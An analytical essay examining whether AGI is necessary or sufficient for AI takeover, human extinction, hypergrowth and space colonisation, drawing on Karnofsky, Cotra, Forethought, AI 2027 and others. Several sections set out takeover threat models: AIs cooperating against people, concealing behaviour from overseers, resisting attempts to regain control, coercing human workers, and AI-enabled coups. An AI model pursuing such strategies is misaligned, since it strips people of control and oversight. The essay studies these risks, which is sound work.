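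Cotra's argument assumes that the AIs want to survive. But even AI that doesn't want to survive would have to keep acting after society had collapsed in order to cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes that people are so numerous and spread out that a disease with a 99.99% fatality rate would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a convincing way for AI to cause human extinction, and concluded that it would be extremely hard but not impossible.

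However, AI that wiped out humanity would only have to last until it had done so. Stored fuel and spare parts might be enough for that, whereas self-sufficient AI has to keep making chips. If the AI then broke down, it would not have taken over in Newman's sense, because it would no longer control anything.

The necessity claim is therefore roughly right for extinction that AI survives, although the figure of 95% is too exact. But AI could take control first and acquire the physical skills it needs later. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control, since it would probably keep that control for billions of years. Extinction might then come long after AGI, even though people's last chance to prevent it came before AGI existed.

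### Winning by numbers

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being much more capable than people, because there could be so many of them. Many descriptions of AI takeover instead involve a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody can resist or talks people into anything. Karnofsky leaves aside whether AIs would want to defeat humanity.

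He supposes that a company develops AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy at human speed takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. With the same amount of computation as the training took, the company could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to pay for more chips, and do research on how to run more copies on each chip.

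The result depends heavily on these figures. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the company could run only about 3 million copies, and the AIs would have to buy or seize far more chips before their numbers rivalled humanity's.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would start with no territory or weapons, and would need human allies, money, and somewhere to run their computers where people couldn't simply switch them off. He expects people to do much of this work for them by putting AI in charge of companies, vehicles, robots and drones because it is profitable.

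He also considers the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep each other in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs cooperated against people, because the outcome would depend on the total strength of each side. But his argument depends heavily on the assumption that they would cooperate. If the 300 million AIs served rival owners or had conflicting goals, they would be more like workers with different employers than a single force fighting people.

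Karnofsky's AI falls short of Newman's AGI because it can't do physical work except by operating machines remotely. If his argument is correct, takeover doesn't require AI that can replace plumbers and nurses. But AI that can do any remote job is still very broad, so the argument doesn't support the idea that a narrow system could take over.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that AI needs even less breadth than this. The AI would need the right mix of skills for competing over resources, but might be unable to write poetry, make bagels or fold clothes. Even after ruling out advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and persuasion beyond the level of the best human con artist, the essay concludes that a takeover-like threat is possible. Its example is Google's staff, who it says could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time, if they could all read each other's minds, remember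 as much as they liked and think a hundred times faster.

That seems plausible, but Google's staff include engineers, lawyers, negotiators, accountants and managers. The example shows that AI could take over without some skills, mostly ones that have little to do with power, but not that it could do so without most of the skills of office workers.

### Ruling people who still do the work

Cotra thinks AIs might take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on other people. About a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service once administered some 300 million people for the British Empire, and they could not have grown the rice or driven the trains themselves. But they also relied on Indian soldiers, police and clerks to govern, and their rule did not last.

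In her conversation with Lee, Cotra described AI that directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, so the workers don't need expertise themselves. Lee agreed that, in theory, AI could run an entire society this way if people were willing. He thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would refuse.

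Scepticism about robots is therefore a poor defence of the necessity claim. If AI learned nearly all office work in ten years but took another thirty to learn physical work, it might be capable of ruling thirty years before Newman's AGI arrived. Slower progress in robotics would make this dangerous period longer.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers AI would need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She asked whether a few thousand might be enough once there were millions of robots. Lee expected the number to be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery jams.

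The number of people AI still depends on matters because a small workforce is much easier to coerce or recruit. Cotra thinks that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few who were threatened or willingly changed sides could make a takeover possible. A government can't easily watch for every such group, but it could at least track this number. Cotra would like researchers to measure it by working through the whole supply chain.

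*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests whether people will be safe for as long as AI needs them. In its model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. AI makes each unit of resources that people hold s times as productive, so people need only 1/s of the stock (a quarter if s is 4) to be as well off as they were before AI.

Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce with all the resources but no human help. If the AI cares nothing for people, it will give up a quarter of the resources only if the other three-quarters, with human help, produce more than everything would produce without it. This means that θ has to be below 75%, or in general

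θ < 1 − 1/s

provided that keeping people at work doesn't take an even larger share. At a θ of 80%, people could still raise the AI's output by up to a quarter, but no bargain would leave both sides better off than they were without each other. In this model, people can lose their bargaining power while they are still useful.

However, θ measures output, not the share of jobs AI can do. If every step in making a chip is essential, AI that can do 95% of the steps can't make any chips on its own. Then θ could stay close to zero until AI had learned almost everything, and people would keep their bargaining power until very late. This is probably the best support Newman could get from the model.

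Even if AI depended completely on people, that might not protect them. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved for nearly everything, but still denied them freedom. As Mohseni points out, a bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargain failed, and AI might be able to make failure much worse for people than life before AI. People might then accept terms that left them poorer and less free, even without violence.

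Mohseni also treats humanity as a single party in most of the results. But millions of workers would have to refuse together, and each might be afraid to go first.

Newman's best reply is that seizing power is easier than keeping it. An AI regime that faced resistance would have to feed people, find saboteurs, repair bridges, keep its soldiers obedient and replace worn-out chips. It would rely on workers for this, and they would know which tasks it couldn't do without them. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, even with the machines and textbooks intact. If he is right, a fairly small number of engineers could gradually bring the regime down by refusing to work.

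This is a serious difficulty for any AI that took over long before it could replace people. But the AI would need people only until it had built enough robots and learned the remaining skills. Suppose resistance has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. AI that needs ten more years to replace its human workers has a 35% chance of keeping control for that long, while AI that needs only two has an 81% chance. On these assumptions, a takeover becomes more likely to last as AI gets closer to self-sufficiency, with no sudden jump when AI reaches 95% of economic activity.

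Taking lasting control therefore probably doesn't require AGI if "AGI" includes physical work. AI would still need to plan over years, recover from mistakes and manage people and organisations. Those abilities would also let it do a large share of office jobs, so a takeover by AI that is still poor at most intellectual work seems unlikely.

People might also give up control without a struggle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer have real influence. Passive loss of control would require less skill from AI because it would not have to overcome resistance. But AI would have to be good enough at many kinds of decisions for people to trust it with them.

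Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI doesn't amount to disempowerment while people keep real authority and could still replace the AI. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people cannot realistically reverse it. It is also unclear whether losing control this way would count as an AI takeover, since people would have agreed to each step even if they hated the result.

### Skill in only a few areas

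Active loss of control seems to require a much narrower set of skills than Newman's 95%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these skills broadly include concealing behaviour from overseers, planning and acting independently in complex settings, and resisting attempts to regain control. They don't include job skills such as roof repair or childcare. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions.

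People could lose control of an AI system without it taking over the world. A system that nobody could shut down might do enormous damage without being able to govern a town.

The same distinction applies to critical infrastructure. AI able to disable power grids or payment systems could make threats, but stopping a power grid is much easier than running one for years. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that AIs with enough destructive power could deter people from attacking their base, as many small countries deter attacks today. That would help the AIs survive and perhaps give them time to grow stronger, but it would not put them in charge of everyone else.

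An exceptionally persuasive AI might be able to get people to do the rest of the work, but Nintil doubts that AI could become much more persuasive than the most persuasive people. Hitler was a skilled speaker, but his audience was already angry about how Germany had fared after the First World War. The essay argues that no amount of skill would have convinced the German public that paperclips were the only thing worth making. Predicting how a society will react is also hard for any intelligence, so an elaborate plan to start a civil war might fail.

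These limits apply more to ruling a country than to recruiting a few helpers. The essay accepts that AI could get a long way with ordinary persuasion and bribery, and that hacking could bring in resources, although the control systems of nuclear power stations are generally not online and the largest data centres have fairly good security. Those judgements date from the time of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and AI has become much better at hacking since then.

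Nintil also points out that the same AI would be harmless in the middle of the Amazon jungle and could do very little in 17th-century London. How capable AI must be to take over therefore depends on the world around it. If armies, factories and government offices already ran on AI, a less capable system might be enough, because it would have less to learn or conquer. Better security and closer supervision would raise the level needed. Even if the necessity claim were true today, it could become false without any improvement in AI, as people gave AI control of more machinery.

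### A few people using AI to seize power

People have carried out many coups without AI, so seizing power in a single country doesn't require AGI. But AI might change how many supporters the plotters need and how long they can stay in power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the point that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that obeyed one person could replace these people and remove that restraint.

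The analysis mostly assumes AI that outperforms top experts at strategy, weapons design, persuasion, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power. It also assumes the AI can do physical work, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Such AI is much closer to Newman's AGI than Karnofsky's remote worker is, although there could still be some jobs it can't do.

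A coup might need much less than this. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so robots would not have to replace a whole army. AI could also help with an ordinary coup, without any robot soldiers, by improving the plotters' strategy and propaganda or finding weaknesses in a constitution.

Hacking alone might also help a small group seize power. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an Anthropic model, argues that such AI helps a few people attack important digital infrastructure more quickly and easily. If they timed the attack well, they might not need overwhelming force. This is a reasonable argument about disruption, but the group would still have to take over the government and get people to obey it.

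The AI capabilities that plotters need depend on who they are. A head of state already has an army, a civil service and legal authority, so AI might only have to replace the people who would refuse to take part. The head of an AI company would start with much better AI but no soldiers. Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI. Three work only if the state has already deployed autonomous weapons. The fourth, building a new force quickly and in secret, requires more industrial skill.

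Permanent rule would require broader AI than the coup itself. Forethought expects that the new rulers could eventually use AI to replace striking workers and even their own supporters, and that a coup in the leading AI country might let them dominate the rest of the world. Replacing a whole workforce would take AI with most of the physical skills in Newman's definition. Until the rulers had such AI, a general strike or a mutiny could still bring them down.

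## Could automated AI research come first?

AI that could only do AI research would fall far short of AGI by Newman's definition, since AI research is a tiny part of the economy. But it might be able to build the AI that does everything else. In that case, the date to watch would be when AI could improve itself, and AGI would be one of the consequences.

The idea of automated AI research dates back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. In 2021 Karnofsky proposed a milestone he called PASTA, meaning AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He argued that such AI could transform the world whether or not it was general enough to count as AGI. PASTA covers every science, so it is much broader than automated AI research. In May 2026, Semafor's *Research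 and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* described AI companies as close to automating their own research, although people were still involved.

### How AI could improve itself

Recursive self-improvement would work roughly like this:

1. A company develops AI that can do the whole of AI research, from choosing questions and designing experiments to building and testing new models.
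2. The company runs a very large number of copies.
3. The copies find ways to get more out of the chips the company already has, so the next model is more capable or cheaper to run.
4. The company puts the new model to work on AI research, and the cycle starts again with more and better researchers.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought guesses that the people behind today's biggest advances number only in the double digits. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* compares replacing them with millions of AI researchers to replacing one family with a city the size of New York. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges the common objection that faster research would soon run into a shortage of hardware. This objection makes step 3 especially important, because better software needs no new chip factories and a company can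 start using it almost at once.

The cycle doesn't have to accelerate, because good ideas may get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If the number of chips is fixed, and AI does research at a rate proportional to the efficiency of its software, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long it would take to make software about a thousand times as efficient if the first doubling took six months.

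| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 510 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | A little over 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

Automating AI research could therefore lead to an explosion or to very little, depending on the value of r, which nobody knows precisely. Software improvements must also have some limit, so the cycle can't accelerate forever, even if r is high.

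In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek also model the wider economy. Advances in one field of research make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that these two feedback loops reinforce each other and can make up for ideas becoming harder to find. The loop through output would be weak if AI only did AI research, which gives some support to the view that broad automation matters more.

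### AI 2027 and its speed-ups

The best-known version of the research-first path is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* summarises the scenario as AI research being fully automated in 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's forecasters, gave only about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

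Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, also from April 2025, examines the forecast. The first of the forecast's five milestones is AI that matches the best human programmers on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The second is a superhuman coder, which can do any programming task that a leading company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. The third is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human researcher's job faster and more cheaply. The fourth is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human researcher. The fifth is superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every mental task.

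AI 2027 estimates how long people would take to get from the superhuman coder to each later milestone in turn, without help from AI or additional chips. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the work. The last two columns below are simple divisions, not AI 2027's own results, because in the forecast the speed-up keeps rising during each step.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up at the start | Time at that speed-up | Time if the speed-up never exceeds 10 |
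|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months | 1.9 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months | 9.5 years |
| Total | 117 years | | Under 2 years | About 12 years |

Newman doubted these speed-ups because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes 95% of a job instantaneous and leaves the other 5% unchanged, the whole job goes only 20 times as fast. For AI to speed up research 250 times, the part it can't accelerate has to be less than 0.4% of the work.

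He thought it would be much more than that, because making a better model involves a lot besides running experiments. People collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check that the model is safe. Improving a model's legal or business skills may require experts in law or business. Newman imagined 200 such activities, with AI vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but little or no better at the last ten. If those ten made up 1% of the work, research could go at most 100 times as fast.

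This was a more exact version of a view Newman had held for some time. In 2023, commenting on LessWrong as snewman, he suggested that debugging complex programs might itself be "AGI-complete", because it mixes exploration, logic and code analysis so thoroughly. He also discussed Davidson's prediction that AI would contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributed to the wider economy. Newman was more conservative about the effect of self-improvement, which he thought would need highly general AI and so become a major force only slightly before AGI.

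### How Newman changed his mind

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the job of the best human researchers, including any task that would otherwise hold them up. It could also run 30 times as fast as a person, which would raise Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000 even if it were no better than people at his ten awkward activities.

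Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he added that milestones this demanding might take longer to reach. His two main remaining doubts were how quickly AI would improve at messy work with no clear way to grade the results, and whether such large speed-ups were possible with fairly fixed supplies of chips, data and human experts.

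The discussion also gave his original argument some unexpected support. Lifland pointed out that programming projects lasting months are often vague, and that it is hard to tell halfway through whether they are going well. AI that mastered them would have overcome many of the obstacles to automating other office work. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would be close to an AGI. Greenblatt thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. He expected AI to automate everything other than vision and physical tasks at around the same time.

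Both sides agree that fully automating AI research takes very broad intellectual ability. But Newman's definition of AGI also requires the ability to do most physical work, such as fixing roofs and caring for patients, which AI researchers don't need to do. Someone does have to build data centres and connect them to the power supply, but an explosion in software alone could use the ones that already exist. By Newman's exact definition, then, automated AI research would probably come before AGI. The gap could be long, and its length depends mostly on robotics.

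### Chips and experiments

Researchers have to train models to test most ideas about AI. Training takes chips, and a million extra researchers would have to share the same chips.

How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose that research needs labour and computing power in equal measure, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Unlimited labour would then only double the pace of research. If that is right, adding AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

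One person replied to Newman with a thought experiment about an AI company that has as many chips as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, who are mediocre and think at a hundredth of the normal speed. The company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. If so, increasing the number, speed and quality of researchers should make progress much faster.

That doesn't quite follow. In the example above, researchers working at a hundredth of the speed would make progress about fifty times slower, even though infinitely fast researchers could only double its pace. Still, it would be a bit of a coincidence if today's companies had almost exactly as much research labour as their chips can use.

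Greenblatt's better argument is about the quality of experiments. He guessed that the median employee at an AI company is about ten times worse at using computing power than the best. An AI two such tenfold gaps above the best employee would get a hundred times as much out of each experiment, so a fixed number of chips would go much further. He saw no sign that the gains from skill at choosing experiments level off within the human range, but the argument assumes they continue well beyond it, which is a large extrapolation.

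In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work rather than research. They also thought that researchers' jobs involve so many different tasks that AI able to do all of them could already do most other jobs. In their view, an increasingly automated economy would make more chips, power stations and laboratory equipment, which would speed up research. AI research could still be among the first intellectual jobs to be automated, but its automation wouldn't get very far ahead of that of other work.

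### Whether AI could learn everything else in a data centre

Even very fast AI research might not produce AI that is good at other things. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that it can't practise most work without access to the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed thinks that automated researchers in an isolated data centre would keep raising AI's test scores without making it much better at the jobs the tests represent.

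Programming is unusually easy for AI to practise because the work is text, and much of it is online. For most other jobs, people have published descriptions and advice but no record of the work being done. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He notes that Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

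AI researchers often reply that future systems will learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that this doesn't help with tasks that have no examples. He also doesn't think AI could make up its own examples, because it couldn't tell whether they were realistic. Automatic graders already make this kind of mistake in programming. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that such graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. For some tasks, the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows, for instance, which of two products customers will prefer until both are on sale.

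Lifland expects skills to transfer much better than this. AI that can pursue long projects in many situations has learned to plan, notice mistakes and change course, which are useful abilities in almost any job. Greenblatt adds that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to learn roughly as efficiently as people do, so it could pick up unfamiliar work quickly.

Reed's best evidence against them is that AI's abilities are still uneven. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI. One of its engineers typically spends a week on an exercise that corrects a single observed failure. If skills transferred easily, AI companies wouldn't need to buy so many of these exercises. But automated AI researchers might take over this kind of work, and thousands of them could do it at once. They would struggle only with exercises where they couldn't tell good performance from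 bad, which may well include exercises for most of the jobs Reed has in mind.

Reed seems to be right that an isolated data centre would have trouble producing a good diplomat, for example, but the delay might not be long once AI left the data centre. New employees don't have a record of every decision their predecessors made, and most manage after a few months. If a million copies of an AI each spent one day in a different workplace and pooled what they learned, they would gain about 2,700 years of experience. Companies would have to let them in, though, and some lessons take years to learn however many copies there are. Reed warns readers that he is making bombastic claims, "often flippantly", and that he would like his conclusion to be true.

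### How much AI research AI does now

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which have good reason to talk up their progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff wrote their own code in the company's early days, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. Code per person has risen eightfold.

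Research may have become less than eight times as fast. If writing code used to take half of researchers' time and now takes an eighth as long, they work about 1.8 times as fast overall. The gain would be smaller if some of the extra code weren't worth writing.

OpenAI has similarly claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it released in February 2026, helped to engineer itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the company's report that many of its researchers and engineers found their jobs fundamentally different from two months earlier.

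Dean Ball made a much bolder forecast in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026. He expected the effective workforce of each leading American AI company to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up nearly all of it. But what those workers could achieve depends on how good their judgement is as well as how many there are.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI development were "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself. This fits the other evidence fairly well. AI is speeding up parts of AI research long before AGI, earlier than Newman's original argument suggested, but it hasn't yet started an explosion.

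Newman has noticed some of this himself. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes programming teams that reportedly used AI agents so aggressively that their output rose every week, with no apparent limit. But these teams were using AI to build software, which is still some way from AI building better AI.

### What it would mean for the four outcomes

If automated AI research comes first and everything else follows quickly, Newman could be wrong about which threshold matters but still right that the outcomes arrive close together. On the simple figures above, AI would go from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in about 14 months. The claim that AGI is necessary could also survive, because if an automated researcher builds an AGI, which then builds a space colony, the colony still required AGI.

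But the claim would be weaker for pandemics and takeover than for hypergrowth and space colonisation. Superintelligence in AI 2027's sense covers only mental tasks, so it could exist before there were enough capable robots to meet Newman's definition of AGI. Hypergrowth and space colonisation would need those robots, but a pandemic or takeover might not, because people could do the physical work. The most dangerous outcomes could therefore become possible first, while most people still had jobs.

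If Reed is right, automated AI research would be a less important milestone, and new abilities would arrive one industry at a time as companies put AI to work. The four outcomes would probably become possible further apart in time. Hacking might be an exception, because AI can practise on computers inside a data centre and check whether each attack succeeded. It can't practise governing a country there, so severe disruption might become possible well before a lasting takeover.

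Newman's order would hold best if Erdil and Barnett are right. AI would then spread through the economy while it was still improving, and the public would see much of this happen. Employment figures would be a reasonable but delayed guide to how close the larger outcomes were.

Reed thinks that AI policy may focus too much on how companies use AI internally. He may be right about how fast other abilities would follow, but that seems a poor reason to stop monitoring internal use. Anyone can see whether AI is replacing lorry drivers, but outsiders learn how much AI research is automated only when a company decides to tell them.

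## Would AI that can do nearly every job be enough for all four?

Newman's sufficiency claim makes an exception for outcomes that might be impossible even with AGI, for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, there may be no disease that can both kill most of the people it infects and keep spreading through a strict lockdown. AGI could not then cause an ultra-deadly pandemic, but the claim would still be true.

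The clause is reasonable, since no AI can do what is physically impossible. But it makes the claim hard to refute. If AGI arrived and the economy kept growing by 3% a year, a defender of the claim could blame a shortage of chips or planning law.

### What would count against the claim

One way to test the claim is to imagine that AI stops getting more capable once it becomes AGI, though it can still become cheaper to run, and that people keep building as many chips, robots and power stations as they can. If an outcome remained impossible, but more capable AI could bring it about with the same equipment, AGI would not be enough for that outcome. If no AI could bring it about, the escape clause would apply.

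The imaginary halt matters because AGI could probably help build superintelligence. Without the halt, anything superintelligence could do would count as something AGI makes possible, so the claim would be true of almost any outcome.

Researchers could run small versions of this test by giving two models the same laboratory, budget and deadline, and seeing whether the better one succeeds where the other keeps failing. A safe trial of an AI takeover would be much harder to arrange.

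It is also hard to separate obstacles that involve AI from those that don't, because more capable AI might need fewer chips, design better robots or find a legal way round a regulation. Few obstacles would be completely unaffected by extra capability, so few are limits on deployment alone.

### Chips, robots and energy

AI that can do every job will not transform an economy that has only enough chips to run a thousand copies of it, but the limit there is the number of copies rather than what each can do.

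The shortage might not last long. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the effective supply of computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each chip do roughly three times as much. At that rate, a thousandfold shortage would last three years. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still cut the cost of a given task to about a quarter each year, and the shortage would last five years. These rates are uncertain, and more advanced AI might need far more computing power than today's.

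Newman's definition of AGI also rules out part of the problem, because it requires AGI to be cost-effective. In Restrepo's model, wages eventually settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. While chips are scarce, that cost is high, and employers are better off keeping most of their staff. AI in such short supply would not yet meet Newman's definition, however capable it was.

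Newman's definition of AGI includes physical work, so if robots lag behind software, AGI arrives later but is no less sufficient. He expects capable robots to follow capable software within a few years. His older essay *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* gives a timeline of a "few decades" for both. In it, he thought the robots' hands might be too clumsy to loosen the muscles around a stiff hip, and they might need a new battery every hour, but they would still be good enough for most construction, farming and car repair.

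Designing a good robot within a few years seems plausible, given how much money it would make, but building enough of them in that time does not. Starting from a million good robots, it would take ten years to reach a billion if the number doubled every year, or five if it doubled every six months. Newman's estimate is therefore plausible only if factories can build robots very quickly or there is already a large stock of robots that need only better software.

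In the older essay, Newman also argues that AI should end shortages of energy and raw materials. Robots would build solar farms and nuclear plants, and factories would turn carbon dioxide from the air into plastics and carbon fibre. He accepts that a few things, such as beachfront property, would stay scarce.

This is convincing for an economy several times richer than today's, but sustained hypergrowth would soon reach the waste-heat limit that might force industry off the planet. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power. If energy use rose in line with output, ten years of hypergrowth would take it to about 20,000 terawatts, a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. More capable AI could find ways to use less energy or move industry into space, but it could not stop the energy used from becoming heat. The escape clause fits this case well, although the limit affects how long hypergrowth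 can last, not whether it can begin.

### The "Unrecognizable Age"

Newman returned to these requirements in a later Second Thoughts essay, *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*. It describes an "Unrecognizable Age", a change as large as the emergence of human beings, which he thinks could begin within decades. This would require AI that can do almost anything people can do, at least as quickly and as well, including work that calls for judgement and taste. Robots would have to do nearly the same for physical tasks, and materials science and manufacturing would have to advance.

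The requirement for better materials suggests that AGI might not be enough on the day it arrives. The sufficiency claim can still hold if AGI can make the advances itself, and Newman expects AI to speed up this research. But the advances take time, and his example shows how much could depend on them.

In the example, a trillion-dollar project lands 10,000 robots on the dwarf planet Ceres in 2055, after 30 years of AI-assisted progress in materials and other technologies. The robots mine Ceres and double their number every year until 2065, when there are 10 million. Fusion power, better materials and economies of scale then cut the doubling time to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion. Without these improvements, the robots would have kept doubling once a year and there would be only about 10 billion, a thousandth as many.

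Newman uses the example mainly to answer people who think that regulation, politics or worries about jobs will stop AI from changing much. He agrees that these things will slow it down "for a while", but on Ceres nobody needs a building permit or loses a job. One reader commented that robots able to build other robots and correct their own errors might manage all this without AGI. That would be a problem for the claim that AGI is necessary, but not for the claim that it is sufficient.

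### Better AI, more AI and faster AI

Some of the outcomes may require work that no person has ever done, such as designing a starship. AI that matches human workers may not be enough for that, even in very large numbers.

AI can think of a new material in seconds, but testing it takes as long as the chemistry takes. Suppose a fusion rocket needs 40 rounds of tests, each lasting six months. The tests then take 20 years, however fast AI thinks between them. A more capable AI that chose its tests well enough to need only ten rounds would finish them in five years. The delay is therefore a limit of capability as well as deployment, because better judgement, unlike faster thinking, can reduce the number of experiments.

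Extra copies are most useful when a problem can be divided into parts and good answers are easy to recognise. If one AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one solution. But if nobody can tell which attempts worked, about five good answers will be hidden among 5,000. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so the attempts may not be independent. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet, in a close game.

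Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the median person on most mental tasks, a lower standard than Newman's. They define superintelligence as AI that could outdo tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. But they leave open which kinds of work such a group could do, because human organisations benefit greatly from their members' different skills and nobody knows how far copies of one model can imitate that variety.

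Ordinary human ability has been enough for many things nobody had done before. The engineers who first put people on the moon had never done it before. If AGI can replace engineers like them, there is no obvious reason it couldn't take on equally new projects.

The most original science may be an exception. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner that AI trained on human ideas can recombine those ideas but can't form fundamentally new ones. They think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only science from before Newton, would arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, AGI could do nearly every existing job and still never discover the physics that some kinds of interstellar travel might need. But most human scientists never make discoveries like that either, and neither hypergrowth nor a factory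 on the Moon seems to depend on them.

Newman expects AI to pass the human level quickly in any case. His older essay gives arithmetic, chess, Go and information retrieval as examples of machines that matched people and soon exceeded them. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the first person to lose to a program in a tournament, in 1967, was an amateur, and it took another 30 years for a computer to defeat the world champion in a match. If AI takes that long to get from ordinary to outstanding at research or strategy, the difference between AGI and something better will matter a great deal.

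### Defeating states

Takeover differs from the other outcomes because the AI faces opponents who respond and may have AI of their own. AI Snake Oil argues that knowledge of how to build advanced models spreads too quickly for any country to keep a long lead. If a government can run as many loyal AGIs as there are AIs trying to overthrow it, being as good as human workers gives the attackers no advantage. They would need to be more capable than the government's AIs, outnumber them, or persuade them to change sides.

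If people lost control passively, AI would not have to defeat anyone. In his older essay, Newman imagines politicians and chief executives with large staffs of AI assistants, whose recommendations are nearly always good and arrive too fast for anyone to check. Like Forethought, he expects AI to free rulers from depending on other people.

These points make it plausible that AGI would be enough for a takeover, provided the AIs wanted control and acted together. They don't show that a takeover would require AGI.

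### Whether the missing 5% could be decisive

AI can qualify as AGI while failing at almost 5% of economic activity. Research and development accounts for roughly 2% of world output and armed forces for about 2.5%. In principle, AI could do everything else and count as AGI, yet be hopeless at inventing a starship or defeating an army.

AI's weaknesses are very unlikely to fall exactly there. Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI results in mathematics, including one on the equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of manuscripts, so research as a whole does not look like the last thing AI will learn. But the example shows that a task's share of the economy is a poor guide to how much an outcome depends on it. The sufficiency claim would be easier to defend if it required AI to be able to do the particular work each outcome needs.

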